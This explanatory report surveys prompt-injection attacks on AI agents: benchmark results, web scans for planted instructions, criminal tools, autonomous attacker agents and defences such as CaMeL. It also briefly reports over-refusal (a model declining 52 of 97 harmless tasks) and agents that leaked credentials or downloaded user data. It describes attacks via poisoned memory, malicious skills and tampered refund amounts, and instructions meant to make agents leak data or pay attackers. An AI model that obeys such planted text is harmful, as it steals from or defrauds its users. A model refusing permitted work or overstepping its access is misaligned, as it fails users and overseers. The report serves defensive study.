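Most tests, including the competition, cover only instructions that arrive in outside content. *AgentCanary*, published in June 2026 by researchers at the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group and three universities, also tests poisoned memory, malicious skills and attacks spread over several sessions. Each of its 496 basic tasks runs in a sealed container with working tools and prepared material, such as a full mailbox or a virtual bank account. The software records what the agent does to files, accounts and network connections.

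A judge model reads the whole record of each run and separately scores whether harm occurred, whether the agent recognised the attack and whether it completed the legitimate task. The main results come from 12 models running in OpenClaw, the assistant from the memory-poisoning and ClawHub studies.

| Kind of attack | What the attacker has at the start | Tasks | Average rate of unsafe outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
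| Instructions in outside content | Text in something the agent will read | 181 | 9% |
| Poisoned memory | A harmful rule already in the agent's memory | 104 | 42% |
| Several sessions | Direct access to the agent as its user | 77 | 51% |
| Malicious skill | A harmful skill already available to the agent | 110 | 62% |

In the memory and skill tasks, the attacker has already completed the first step, so these rates do not mean that a thief is seven times as likely to succeed with a skill as with an email. If one in ten attempts to poison an agent's memory succeeded, and the agent acted on the poisoned entry 42% of the time, the complete attack would work about 4% of the time. The attacks over several sessions are even less like a stranger's email, because the malicious user talks to the agent directly, first planting something and later triggering it. Unsafe outcomes include deleted files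 and unauthorised payments as well as leaked data.

The table shows that agents rarely question something once it is part of their own set-up. The skills in the test were real malicious skills from public collections, and many also did something useful, so the agent could not judge them by their descriptions alone. This makes checks before installation more important, because the agent is unlikely to catch a malicious skill that they miss.

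The 9% for outside content may understate the risk, because Li and colleagues used attack templates from earlier benchmarks, which developers have had time to train against. These attacks led to unsafe outcomes in at most 1.1% of tasks for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but in 20% to 37% for GLM-4.7-Flash, a small model.

Some models avoided harm from attacks they did not clearly recognise. Attacks in outside content succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 less than 5% of the time, but the model clearly recognised the attack in only 3% to 11% of tasks. Li and colleagues worry that such a model could fail against a more adaptive attacker. That is plausible, although Sonnet 4.5 also resisted the competition's human attackers well. The more immediate problem for a company is that an agent cannot report an attack it does not recognise.

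Claude Opus 4.6 judged all these tests. It was also one of the 12 models tested, and it came first with an overall score of 83.9, against 69.7 for the runner-up. The researchers chose it as the judge because its judgments matched people's best in a small pilot. It scored GPT-5.4 above itself on the fixed direct requests, but a second judge from another company would still have made the ranking more convincing.

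### Attacks that tamper with the task

In most earlier tests, the planted text tries to give the agent a new task, such as forwarding a file when it is supposed to be summarising emails. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks that leave the agent on its original task but corrupt the result. Researchers at Amazon released the benchmark in November.

In one case, an agent must settle a buyer's complaint about a damaged item. The user tells it to take the refund amount from the platform's order record, where the authorised amount is $899.99. The buyer's evidence gives a figure of $1,074.99. An agent that pays the higher amount has used the right tool for the right task, and nothing in its list of actions looks wrong.

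Zhang and colleagues therefore define an attack differently, as planted text meant to influence a decision that its source has no right to make, even if the text contains no instruction. A buyer, for example, may describe the damage but has no authority to set the refund. To keep the test fair, every task states which source should settle the decision. If the user had only asked what the buyer was claiming, the buyer's false statement would be misinformation and outside the test.

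There are 90 such cases, set in a company's office, an open-source software project and an online marketplace. Each has up to six kinds of attack, which have the same harmful result but misrepresent different things to the agent, such as a goal, a rule or a fact. Each of five models went through 1,433 attacked runs, which included several wordings of each kind of attack and one attack per case that combined different kinds.

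Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time on average, from 11.1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% on DeepSeek V3.1. The researchers also ran the attacks with a defence that looks for planted instructions in tool results and removes them:

| What the planted text misrepresents | Success with no defence | Success with the removal defence |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| The rule for deciding | 21.2% | 5.4% |
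| What an action will lead to | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| Which actions are possible | 19.0% | 3.9% |
| What a piece of data means | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| The current facts | 18.6% | 12.1% |
| Several of these together | 21.8% | 14.0% |

The defence stops about five in six of the attacks in the first row, which are closest to what older benchmarks test, but only about one in three of those that use false statements of fact, probably because these read like ordinary business information. Rewording the attacks did not remove the gap. A second defence, which restricts the agent to tools and inputs that suit the user's request, barely helped, and 15.4% of attacks still succeeded. The tampered action normally uses a tool that the task requires, and only a detail such as the amount is wrong.

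Models also recognize some kinds of manipulation less often than others. When Sonnet 4.5 resisted an attack on its goal, it explicitly identified the manipulation 69.2% of the time, but it did so much less often for attacks involving false facts or misread data.

Many of these cases are closer to fraud than to data theft, but some of the details attackers changed were recipients and access levels. If a supplier's email gives the wrong address for the auditor and the agent sends a confidential report there, it has leaked the report while doing what the user asked.

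The 17.0% rate applies only when the agent reaches the decision the attacker intended. The attackers did not know the user's exact request, so the researchers paired each attack with a task that would lead to that decision. An outside supplier would have to wait for such a task, so the rate over all its attempts would be lower.

### One model, many rates

Claude Sonnet 4.5 took part in all three studies, which makes it possible to see how much the test affects the result:

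| Test | Attack | Success or unsafe outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Public competition | People revising their attacks, with every attempt counted | 1.0% |
| *AgentCanary*, outside content | Three fixed templates | 3.3% to 4.4% |
| Task tampering | Prepared text that fits the task | 11.1% |
| *AgentCanary*, direct requests | A malicious user, fixed wording | 32.6% |
| *AgentCanary*, several sessions | A malicious user who plants something first | 41.6% |

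The same model can therefore have an attack success rate of 1% or 42%, depending on the test. The test with skilled human attackers gives the lowest rate, partly because it counts all their failed experiments and requires them to hide the attack. A buyer who sees one supplier advertise 1% and another 11% cannot tell which product is safer unless both used the same test.

Results can also be hard to compare when studies use the same label for different attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 gives a low failure rate for attacks delivered directly in chat and a higher one for attacks that arrive through tools and outside content. *AgentCanary* found that direct requests were more dangerous than planted text. These findings may not conflict, because *AgentCanary*'s direct requests come from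 a user who openly wants something harmful, and its planted texts were standard ones.

### Is resistance improving?

The most useful comparisons run old and new models through the same attacks. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks from the competition on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not taken part. Of these, 16% worked, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison is biased against Gemini 2.5 Pro because some of the attacks had originally succeeded against it, but there were at most nine of those per scenario, or 369 in all. Even if all 369 worked against it again, the success rate for the remaining attacks would be about 36% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and at most 19% against Gemini 3 Pro.

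Anthropic's own tests also suggest that attacks succeed less often against newer models. According to a consultancy's summary of the Claude Fable 5 system card (Digital Applied, 2026), adaptive attacks on coding agents succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with fewer restrictions, had the best result yet on an outside prompt-injection benchmark by Gray Swan. Gray Swan gives developers the attacks from its competitions that worked on their models, so some of the progress on its tests may come from familiarity with its style of attack.

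Results from different system cards are harder to compare. No attacks succeeded against Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding test in February, according to VentureBeat. The higher rate for Opus 4.8, 2.09%, more likely reflects a harder test than a decline in resistance to attacks. Anthropic found Sonnet 5 more robust than Sonnet 4.6, but used a new benchmark for part of the Sonnet 5 testing. A score of zero also doesn't prove that attacks never succeed. If 200 independent attempts all fail, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, since an attack with that rate would fail 200 times in a row about 5% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

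The rates are also hard to compare because the tests differed in their safeguards. Anthropic reports a rate of at most 0.3% for its browser agent with all safeguards on, while the competition's 0.5% for Opus 4.5 is for the model with no extra protection.

None of the three studies included Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, so their rates are not estimates for those models. Anthropic has continued to test for prompt injection, and the table of contents of *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows that the company's card for Fable 5.2 has a section on prompt injection in agents. If the trend within each model family has held, the newest models should resist the competition's attacks better than their predecessors did.

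Some earlier studies reported success rates of 50% to 80% for planted instructions. Rates against the strongest models are now mostly lower, at least when an attacker has one try with a familiar kind of text. Weaker models are still in that range when they face attacks that have already worked elsewhere. In the replay, 53% of attacks succeeded against Qwen3 VL and 51% against Amazon's Nova 1 Premier. Companies often choose cheaper models for routine work such as sorting mail.

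The evidence of improvement also comes almost entirely from tests of planted instructions. *AgentCanary* tested attacks using malicious skills and poisoned memory once, on models from roughly the same period, and task tampering had no benchmark of this kind before November, so it is too early to say whether newer models resist those attacks better.

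## Is data theft through agents already happening?

Test results measure how often an attack works when someone tries it, but not how many criminals are trying or what they have stolen. Four kinds of report are relevant to those questions, and journalists sometimes confuse them, as in the headline that attributed the ReLeak research to hackers.

| Kind of report | What it establishes | Example |
|---|---|---|
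| A flaw shown by researchers | The theft works in a test | EchoLeak |
| A planted instruction found online | Someone put the text where an agent could read it | A web page asking AI visitors for passwords |
| An attempt against a real agent | An agent in ordinary use received the text | Alibaba Cloud's replies to a developer's agent |
| A confirmed loss | Data reached someone not entitled to it | The decoy keys that thieves took in the Dragos study |

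Most of the evidence about planted instructions belongs in the first two rows. Publicly confirmed thefts are rare. Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (2026), a security company's post from 1 May, reported only a handful of known victims of prompt injection. Cline may be one of them, since someone apparently used planted text to get a publishing credential out of the company's sorting agent.

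Reports of new flaws, by contrast, arrive steadily. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four research teams that broke AI agents within ten days in July. Their targets ranged from Claude for Chrome to agents' memory. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes how Rovo, an agent from the software company Atlassian, could leak internal documents and task records without the user clicking anything, even if a company had limited web searches. These are real products, and a criminal could find the same flaws. But the number of reports depends on how many researchers are looking, so many reports in one month aren't evidence of many thefts.

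### Google's scan of the web

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for planted instructions on the public web. The search used Common Crawl, a public archive whose monthly snapshots each contain 2 to 3 billion pages, mostly static ones such as blogs and forums.

Software first searched for pages containing well-known prompt-injection wording, such as phrases addressed to any AI that might be reading. Google's Gemini model then assessed the purpose of each suspicious passage and whether it fit the rest of the page, and people reviewed the results. Matching phrases alone would have been nearly useless, because most early matches came from research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection.

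Much of what remained was unrelated to theft. Some site owners played pranks, such as telling AI assistants to tweet like a bird. Others wanted assistants to add context to their summaries, recommend a business over its competitors or leave the site alone. One owner tried to send AI visitors to a page that never finished loading.

Google found only a few instructions aimed at stealing data. According to SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low*, some were meant to make the AI collect credentials and internet addresses and email them to the attacker. The example Google showed came from a site owner running an experiment. Google also looked for theft techniques that researchers published in 2025 and saw no significant use of them, which suggested that attackers had not yet adopted this research at scale.

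Google repeated the search on several snapshots and found that the malicious category grew 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The category also includes instructions to delete a user's files, so this is not a growth rate for data theft alone. Google's post doesn't give the underlying counts, so the absolute increase could be small, such as from 25 pages to 33.

Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or disallow crawlers, which excludes most social media. Google acknowledges this gap and plans a separate study of planted instructions on social media. The absence of email is probably more important for data theft. EchoLeak and ReLeak both began with an email, so an archive of web pages would not contain real attacks of that kind, even if there were many.

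The search was also better at finding crude attacks than careful ones because it started from familiar phrases. A competent thief would avoid the phrases that filters look for, and the EchoLeak email read like ordinary office instructions. The search method may therefore explain some of the low sophistication that Google observed, although it can't explain all of the harmless pranks.

### Thirteen attempts among 15,387 instructions

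*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026), an academic study from the same month, provides the counts that Google's post lacks. It searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot for 3,963 phrases, covering 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). Two reviewers then separated real instructions from tutorials and news articles, judging similar matches in groups.

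Of 27,860 matches in Common Crawl, 12,075 were real instructions to an AI. They were on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. The researchers found another 3,312 through Censys and Shodan, for a total of 15,387. They then worked out what each instruction was for:

| Apparent purpose | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
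| Protect personal information or copyrighted text | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the AI's task, with no clear further aim | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Obtain data | 13 | 10 |

The rows add up to more than the total because some instructions had several purposes. Of the 13 that sought data, nine asked for the AI's standing instructions and only four asked for secrets.

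Most of these instructions seem to come from a dispute between site owners and companies that scrape their pages. Site operators had placed 80.6% of the Common Crawl instructions on their own sites, while only 1.8% came from users, for example in comments. The GitHub demonstration by Invariant Labs depended on a stranger adding text to a site that the agent's owner trusted, and the study found little of that on the open web.

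Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the instructions work, in 5,200 trials with 13 models that summarised web pages. Models followed the instructions at most 8% of the time, with the highest rate among smaller models reading a page as plain text. When the input kept the page's structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. The task was only to summarise a page, so these rates don't measure theft.

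The study and Google's scan both found that attempts to steal data through web pages were rare. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because both searched Common Crawl for known phrases, and so would have missed many of the same attacks. The October 2025 snapshot is also more than a year old.

### What security companies see

Security companies report more serious cases, partly because they look for malicious sites instead of sampling the whole web. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, uses data from Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against such attacks. In December 2025, Unit 42 found a scam advertisement for "military glasses" with 24 attempts on its page to persuade an AI reviewer to approve it. A second site was designed to make agents buy a subscription for their users, and a third was designed to obtain a company's contact data.

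Unit 42 concludes that criminals are using planted instructions, though it says it knows of no confirmed case in which these fooled a working ad checker. Its evidence shows that scammers have written such instructions, but a page containing them can sit online for months without affecting any agent.

Unit 42's severity ratings call for the same caution. Defenders can rarely see which techniques succeed, so Unit 42 rated each case by what its author seemed to want. A one-line instruction to delete a database is therefore rated "critical", while the advertisement, with its 24 attempts and fake customer comments, is rated only "high". Google considered a similar crude instruction to delete files unlikely to work.

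Forcepoint, another security company, searched public websites for suspicious phrases at about the time of Google's scan. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Forcepoint found attempts at payment fraud. One page contained the full details of a PayPal payment for an agent to make, and another contained text meant to steer agents to a donation link. A third piece of text seemed to be a test, perhaps to find out which AI systems would respond before its author tried something worse.

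The same templates appeared on several domains, which Forcepoint takes as a sign of organised tools. This could also mean that people copy each other. Site owners evidently do, since 54 templates accounted for 95% of all instructions in the study by Khodayari and colleagues. Neither Forcepoint nor Google found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported more attacks aimed at payments. The security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to get agents to send cryptocurrency. Criminals may prefer money to data because they can spend money at once but have to sell stolen data or find a use for it.

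Check Point, also a security company, reportedly saw detections rise fivefold between March and May 2026. A multiple alone doesn't show whether the number went from ten to fifty or from ten thousand to fifty thousand. It also can't be set against Google's 32% as if both measured the same trend, because each group counted something different:

| Source | What it counts | What the count leaves open |
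|---|---|---|
| Google | Archived web pages with known phrases | Email, social media, and whether any agent obeyed |
| Khodayari and colleagues | Separate instructions, checked by reviewers | Email, unusual wording, and anything after October 2025 |
| Unit 42 | Cases from a security company's own data | How common such cases are on the web as a whole |
| Forcepoint | Pages found by hunting for known phrases | How common they are, and whether anyone lost money |
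| Check Point | Detections by a security company | Whether attacks increased or detection improved |

None of these sources counts stolen data, and none counts agents that obeyed a thief.

### Criminal interest since the summer

Evidence that criminals want to use planted instructions has grown stronger since the spring. *Notes from Underground*, a July 2026 report from the email security vendor Proofpoint, found tools for sale on closed criminal forums, from about $150 a month, that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with instructions for AI agents. Some of the examples Proofpoint obtained were designed to get financial files or passwords. Like PleaseFix, the calendar tool reaches agents through calendar invitations.

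The sale of a product doesn't show that anyone has used it to steal data. Proofpoint describes the methods as experimental and doubts that an agent would read the text in one of the PDF files as its makers intended. It had not seen criminals use hidden text in email regularly or on a large scale. Proofpoint speculates that they have little reason to change while deceiving people still works so well. For example, a thief who can persuade an employee to type a password into a fake login page doesn't need to learn how the employee's agent works. This explanation fits the evidence.

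Public reports have confirmed several data losses since the summer, but none has been publicly attributed to an instruction planted for an agent. Dragos discovered through its decoys that intruders had taken customers' prompts from hosting companies. Together AI lost stored prompts after its own coding agent accidentally published a credential. One of Anthropic's models downloaded a real company's user data during a test, with no thief involved.

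Exposed credentials and careless suppliers have led to more confirmed losses than malicious emails to agents, which matters to a company deciding what to protect first. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because stolen credentials usually leave clearer evidence when someone uses them.

### Attackers with agents of their own

Criminals also run agents themselves. In these cases the agent belongs to the thief, who doesn't have to trick anyone else's.

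Perplexity, the maker of the Comet browser, disclosed in December 2026 that an AI agent had targeted its systems. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) reports that the agent spent two weeks in late October and early November trying to find a way in. It was looking for cloud credentials that would let its operator use two of the newest AI models through Amazon's Bedrock service at someone else's expense.

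The agent ran almost entirely on its own, using an open-source program called CAIRN. It spread its activity across more than 40 disposable accounts and about 290 intermediary addresses, so that no single account revealed the full extent of the search. At one point it sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes. Perplexity's agent platform flagged the activity on 2 November, and the company says the intruder reached no internal services, private customer data or secrets.

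Markovic (2026) reports in *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* that the attacks stole secrets from two other companies. Investigators found a server containing more than 10,000 of the operation's working files. The Hacker News does not name the companies. The account comes from Perplexity, which has an interest in describing a formidable attacker and a successful defence, but the losses elsewhere make the threat hard to dismiss.

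SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* covers an earlier case, which Google's investigators described in a September report. A thief, probably after money, broke into an organisation's cloud systems and then set up a team of agents. The agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours, fixing their own technical problems along the way.

In November, Google reported what it believes is the first cyberattack that AI carried out from start to finish. Otto (2026) writes in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the system studied software updates to work out which flaws they fixed, then attacked sites that had not yet installed them. Data on the attackers' server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites.

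Attackers can use stolen access to AI models to run further attacks. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a hacking tool sold on criminal forums runs on such access. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes another group's agent, which takes over exposed AI models and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency.

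#### What happens when attacks get cheaper

Cheaper attacks make low success rates more worthwhile. Leaving aside the risk of arrest and the cost of preparation, an attempt pays on average when

p × V > c

where p is the chance of success, V is what the stolen data is worth to the thief and c is the cost of one attempt. Suppose the data is worth $500. If each attempt costs $5, the thief needs a success rate above 1%. If an agent brings the cost down to five cents, anything above 0.01% is enough. These prices are invented, but a model that gives in to 0.5% of attempts, as Claude Opus 4.5 did in Gray Swan's competition, would be a poor target at the first price and a good one at the second.

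Google similarly expects planted instructions to become more common and more sophisticated, because agents have become more valuable targets and attackers have made attacks cheaper by using agents of their own.

Growth may be slower than this because attacks that take little effort are often clumsy. After the makers of PHP, a widely used web programming language, fixed two flaws in October, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days, but most did not work, according to Otto. Google also found that automated attacks leave many traces because they are built for speed rather than stealth, and the 48,000 requests would have been hard for Perplexity to miss.

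Easier hacking may also lead some criminals to rely less on planted instructions. The agent that attacked Perplexity looked for exposed credentials and poorly protected services, much as a human intruder would. As long as those are easy to find, a thief with a capable agent has less need to trick someone else's agent.

### Why the counts mislead

A security company can count only what its own products and searches detect. If it gains customers, or updates its software to recognise a new phrase, its detections will rise even if criminals do nothing new. Attacks on companies that use another vendor, or none, don't appear in its count. Small firms that connect an agent to their email without buying protection for it are probably the least visible.

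Counts from the open web are misleading for a different reason, because the number of pages is a poor measure of how many people are responsible for them. In the data from Khodayari and colleagues, one template appeared on 1,463 pages but only two hosts, so one or two site owners could be responsible for all of them. Another appeared on 1,019 pages across 1,018 hosts. The first looks more widespread by page count, but the second reached hundreds of times as many hosts.

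Security advice can look like an attack. Unit 42's article opens with a notice telling AI agents not to follow the commands quoted in the article. The academic study counted matching text as a planted instruction if it functioned as an instruction to an AI, as this notice arguably does.

These problems can make attacks look more common than they are, but successful thefts can go uncounted because they can look like normal work. An agent that sends a file to an outside address may be serving a thief or answering a supplier, and the log entry can be the same either way. In the PleaseFix demonstration, the Comet browser stole files and still gave the user the expected answer. In the six-hour credential theft, the agents' traffic came from the victim's own addresses and so looked legitimate, according to SiliconANGLE. Careful, successful thefts are therefore harder to count than crude, failed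 attempts.

This makes the small number of confirmed victims hard to interpret. Criminals may rarely use planted instructions, or they may use them well and victims rarely notice. Proofpoint's report slightly supports the first explanation. It found growing interest on criminal forums, but the tools for sale were still experimental and criminals still mainly targeted people. If planted instructions were already making a lot of money, more criminals would probably have switched to them. Forums reveal less about spies, though, because spies have no reason to advertise.

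Gaps in disclosure hide flaws as well as thefts. Companies have paid bug bounties for some agent flaws that never received a public identifier, so customers may never learn that those flaws existed. EchoLeak does have an identifier, which lets customers look it up and researchers count it. Vendors can also decline to treat a behaviour as a flaw, as ServiceNow did when it told AppOmni that its agents were working as intended.

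Microsoft repaired EchoLeak, a flaw in Copilot, on its own servers, so customers didn't need to install anything. Microsoft's record for the flaw marks it as not exploited, but a customer could check that independently only with a log from before the repair, showing what Copilot had read and which outside addresses the chat window had contacted.

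## How far do defences reduce the risk?

A developer can train the model to resist planted instructions, filter the text it reads, narrow the agent's permissions or restrict the channels through which data could leave. Training and filters work only some of the time. Ordinary code can enforce limits on permissions and channels whatever the model outputs, but someone has to set those limits correctly.

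### Training the model

During training, developers show a model planted instructions and reward it for carrying on with the user's task. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) explains that Google uses its own testers, automated attack programs and paid outside researchers to look for new attacks, and software to generate variants of each one for training. Google then simulates attacks on products such as Gmail and Docs with and without each defence. Gavish writes that attacks now succeed less often against Gemini but gives no rates.

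Training agents on more attacks doesn't always make them safer. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that doing so left agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times.

Training may also make a model refuse harmless work. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found that Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 tasks that contained no attack. The test adapts a well-known prompt-injection benchmark, and they suspect that the model associated it with attacks. If so, the model would refuse much less often in ordinary office work.

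### Filtering the text

Some filters block text that looks malicious, and others remove the suspicious parts and pass on the rest. A simpler method repeats the user's task after the outside text. Filters are easy to add to an existing agent and quick to update. For example, Google can block a specific new attack by changing a configuration file, which is faster than retraining a model.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) warns that filters usually miss fully developed attacks, because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. One attack that outside researchers reported to OpenAI in 2025 read like a routine follow-up about staff restructuring. In testing, it worked half the time with a particular user request. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) notes that many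 published defences that rely on training or filters did much worse against attackers who adapted to them.

### Narrowing permissions

Least privilege limits what a successful attack can reach. Short-lived credentials, which Cline adopted after its incident, do little against an attacker who tricks the agent while its credential is still valid.

A company can also give an agent its own identity instead of letting it use an employee's. The agent can then have less access than the employee, its actions appear under its own name in the logs, and the company can shut it off without locking the employee out. A separate identity would have made the PleaseFix theft easier to trace but would not by itself have stopped it.

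Software outside the model can enforce such limits on a developer's computer. Sophos describes a tool called nono that blocks access to sensitive files when an agent starts and keeps credentials out of the agent's memory. The model can't override these restrictions, which also help prevent accidental leaks.

### Controlling the exits

A sandbox isolates an agent from other files and programs, and it can restrict network access. OpenClaw can run its tools in a sandbox, but users have to turn this on. Its documentation calls the sandbox "not a perfect security boundary". *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits email, a planted instruction can still make the agent send data out that way.

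Some developers allow connections only to well-known websites. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) argues that this falls short because trusted sites may redirect visitors elsewhere, and a strict list produces so many warnings that people learn to click through them. OpenAI instead uses a separate program, with no access to anyone's conversations, to record addresses it finds on the public web. ChatGPT can load an address automatically only if that exact address is in the record. An address with a user's salary added to it almost certainly won't be, so ChatGPT must try another site or show the user a warning.

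This check would probably have stopped a leak like EchoLeak, in which an image request carried the data. The check covers only data in the address, so email and other channels need their own controls.

OpenAI also offers a stricter setting, Lockdown Mode. It limits browsing to stored copies of pages, so browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network, and it turns off agent mode, deep research and file downloads. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) recommends it for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and says most users don't need it. OpenAI launched it for organisations in February and extended it to personal accounts in June.

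OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* states that the setting does not guarantee that data can't leave. In company-managed workspaces, administrators decide which apps stay connected, and data can still leave through an app that can write somewhere an outsider can read. The setting leaves memory unchanged, and planted text can still make an answer wrong.

### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the lethal trifecta into a design rule. In any one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

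- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three properties, the agent must not work autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer needs another reliable way to check them. Property C is broader than Willison's exit for data because it also includes actions such as deleting a file.

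To apply the rule, a designer identifies which properties the task needs and restricts another. Meta's example research assistant reads web pages (A) and submits forms (C), so it runs in a browser without the user's logins. An internal coding agent has B and C, so it reads only material from approved authors. An agent can also switch properties during a session, for example by browsing the web first and then permanently losing the ability to communicate before it opens internal files. Planted text may still be in its context, but the agent has no way to send the files out.

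The exception for human approval is a weak point because people readily approve an agent's requests, and Meta itself mentions users who blindly confirm warnings. Persistent memory is another weak point. Meta treats a new session as a fresh start, but a note planted in a session with A and B can be recalled in one with B and C. To close this gap, a designer would have to treat any memory that may come from outside text as an untrustworthy input.

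Meta also cautions that the rule does not cover agents' own mistakes. A coding agent with B and C could follow it and still post private screenshots in a public repository.

### CaMeL fixes the plan first

Google DeepMind's *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) introduced CaMeL (CApabilities for MachinE Learning). It builds on Willison's Dual LLM pattern from 2023, in which one model uses tools but never reads outside text, and a second model reads outside text but has no tools. Willison's *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains a flaw that DeepMind found in this pattern. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. Someone who tampers with the notes can't add an action, but can replace the address so that the assistant sends the document to the wrong person.

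CaMeL tracks where each piece of data came from as well. If the project manager asks it to find the contractor's address in the latest email and send a reminder about a site meeting, it works as follows:

1. A planning model reads the request and the descriptions of the tools, but no email. It writes a short program that gets the latest email, extracts an address and sends the reminder.
2. Separate software, the interpreter, runs the program. It stores the email without showing it to the planning model.
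3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and must return its answer in the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it. The tags are the "capabilities" in the name. Because the address came from an email, it inherits the email's untrusted status.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. If the policy doesn't accept the address, the interpreter blocks the message or asks the manager.

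Because the program exists before any model reads the email, an instruction planted in the email can't add a step to the program. The instruction can still change a value, such as the address, but the policy limits how the agent can use that value.

The design also improves privacy. The company hosting the planning model receives the manager's request but not the emails, and the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's own machine. An intruder at that company, like those Dragos detected, would then get the request but not the emails.

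### How much work does CaMeL lose?

Peters-Gill and colleagues gave 112 multi-step professional tasks to an orchestrator with four agents under it. With CaMeL on every agent, the share of tasks completed fell by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, it fell by 13.4 points. The researchers set no data policies, so the drop comes only from fixing the plan in advance. The planning model has to write code for results it hasn't seen, and it fails if it guesses their format wrongly.

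Security policies further reduce the number of tasks CaMeL completes. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports tests in which CaMeL ran three times on each of 16 banking tasks. Without policies, it completed 66.7% with GPT-5.2 and 70.8% with MiMo-v2.5. With policies on, it completed 37.5% with either model. The margins of error are above 20 points because there were so few tasks, but the drop was large for both models. A strict policy will always block some of these tasks, such as paying a bill based on whatever a file contains.

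Kolluri and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, cite losses of up to 30% for designs of this kind but argue that the usual comparison is unfair because it sets a protected agent that gets no human help against an unprotected one that can take any action without approval. Real products often ask for approval before consequential actions, so the researchers counted approvals. With the model o3-mini, an ordinary agent needed about 48 approvals across the tasks it completed. FIDES, a Microsoft design similar to CaMeL, needed about 19 and completed a similar share of tasks. When nobody was available to give approval, the ordinary agent completed 24.3% of tasks and FIDES 50.1%.

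This is a good argument for companies that would otherwise have someone approve every important action, but it matters less to those that have already turned approvals off. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that CaMeL is also much slower than filters, because the planning model has to write longer programs.

### CaMeL's successors in 2026

Several newer designs try to recover some of the lost work. Prudentia, by Kolluri and colleagues, gives the planning model the policies that apply so that it can plan around them. It can also ask the user to endorse a source once instead of approving each action, so a colleague's email listing ten jobs requires one decision instead of ten. Prudentia completed 59.1% of tasks without any approvals, compared with 50.1% for FIDES. However, one careless endorsement lets through everything in the email, and the researchers assumed that people would stop harmful actions.

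Randori, by Garby and colleagues, tests its program on made-up tool results before running it on real data. The planning model can also decide in advance to trust particular outside data if the task requires it. With its protections on, Randori completed between 64.6% and 75% of the banking tasks, depending on the model, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had told the agent to make a payment by following the instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Tracking the data's source doesn't solve this, because the user wanted the agent to follow the file.

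Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. In some cases, a program could reveal a secret by skipping a step, and CaMeL did not mark the result as secret. They wrote computer-checked proofs that their own interpreter has no flaws of this kind.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check before the program starts. CaMeL checks each tool call as it happens, so a policy may stop a task partway through. CaMeLoT checks every path through the program for policy violations, and the planning model can use any it finds to repair the plan. CaMeLoT may reject some safe plans because it also considers paths that would never occur.

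#### Several agents, or a screen

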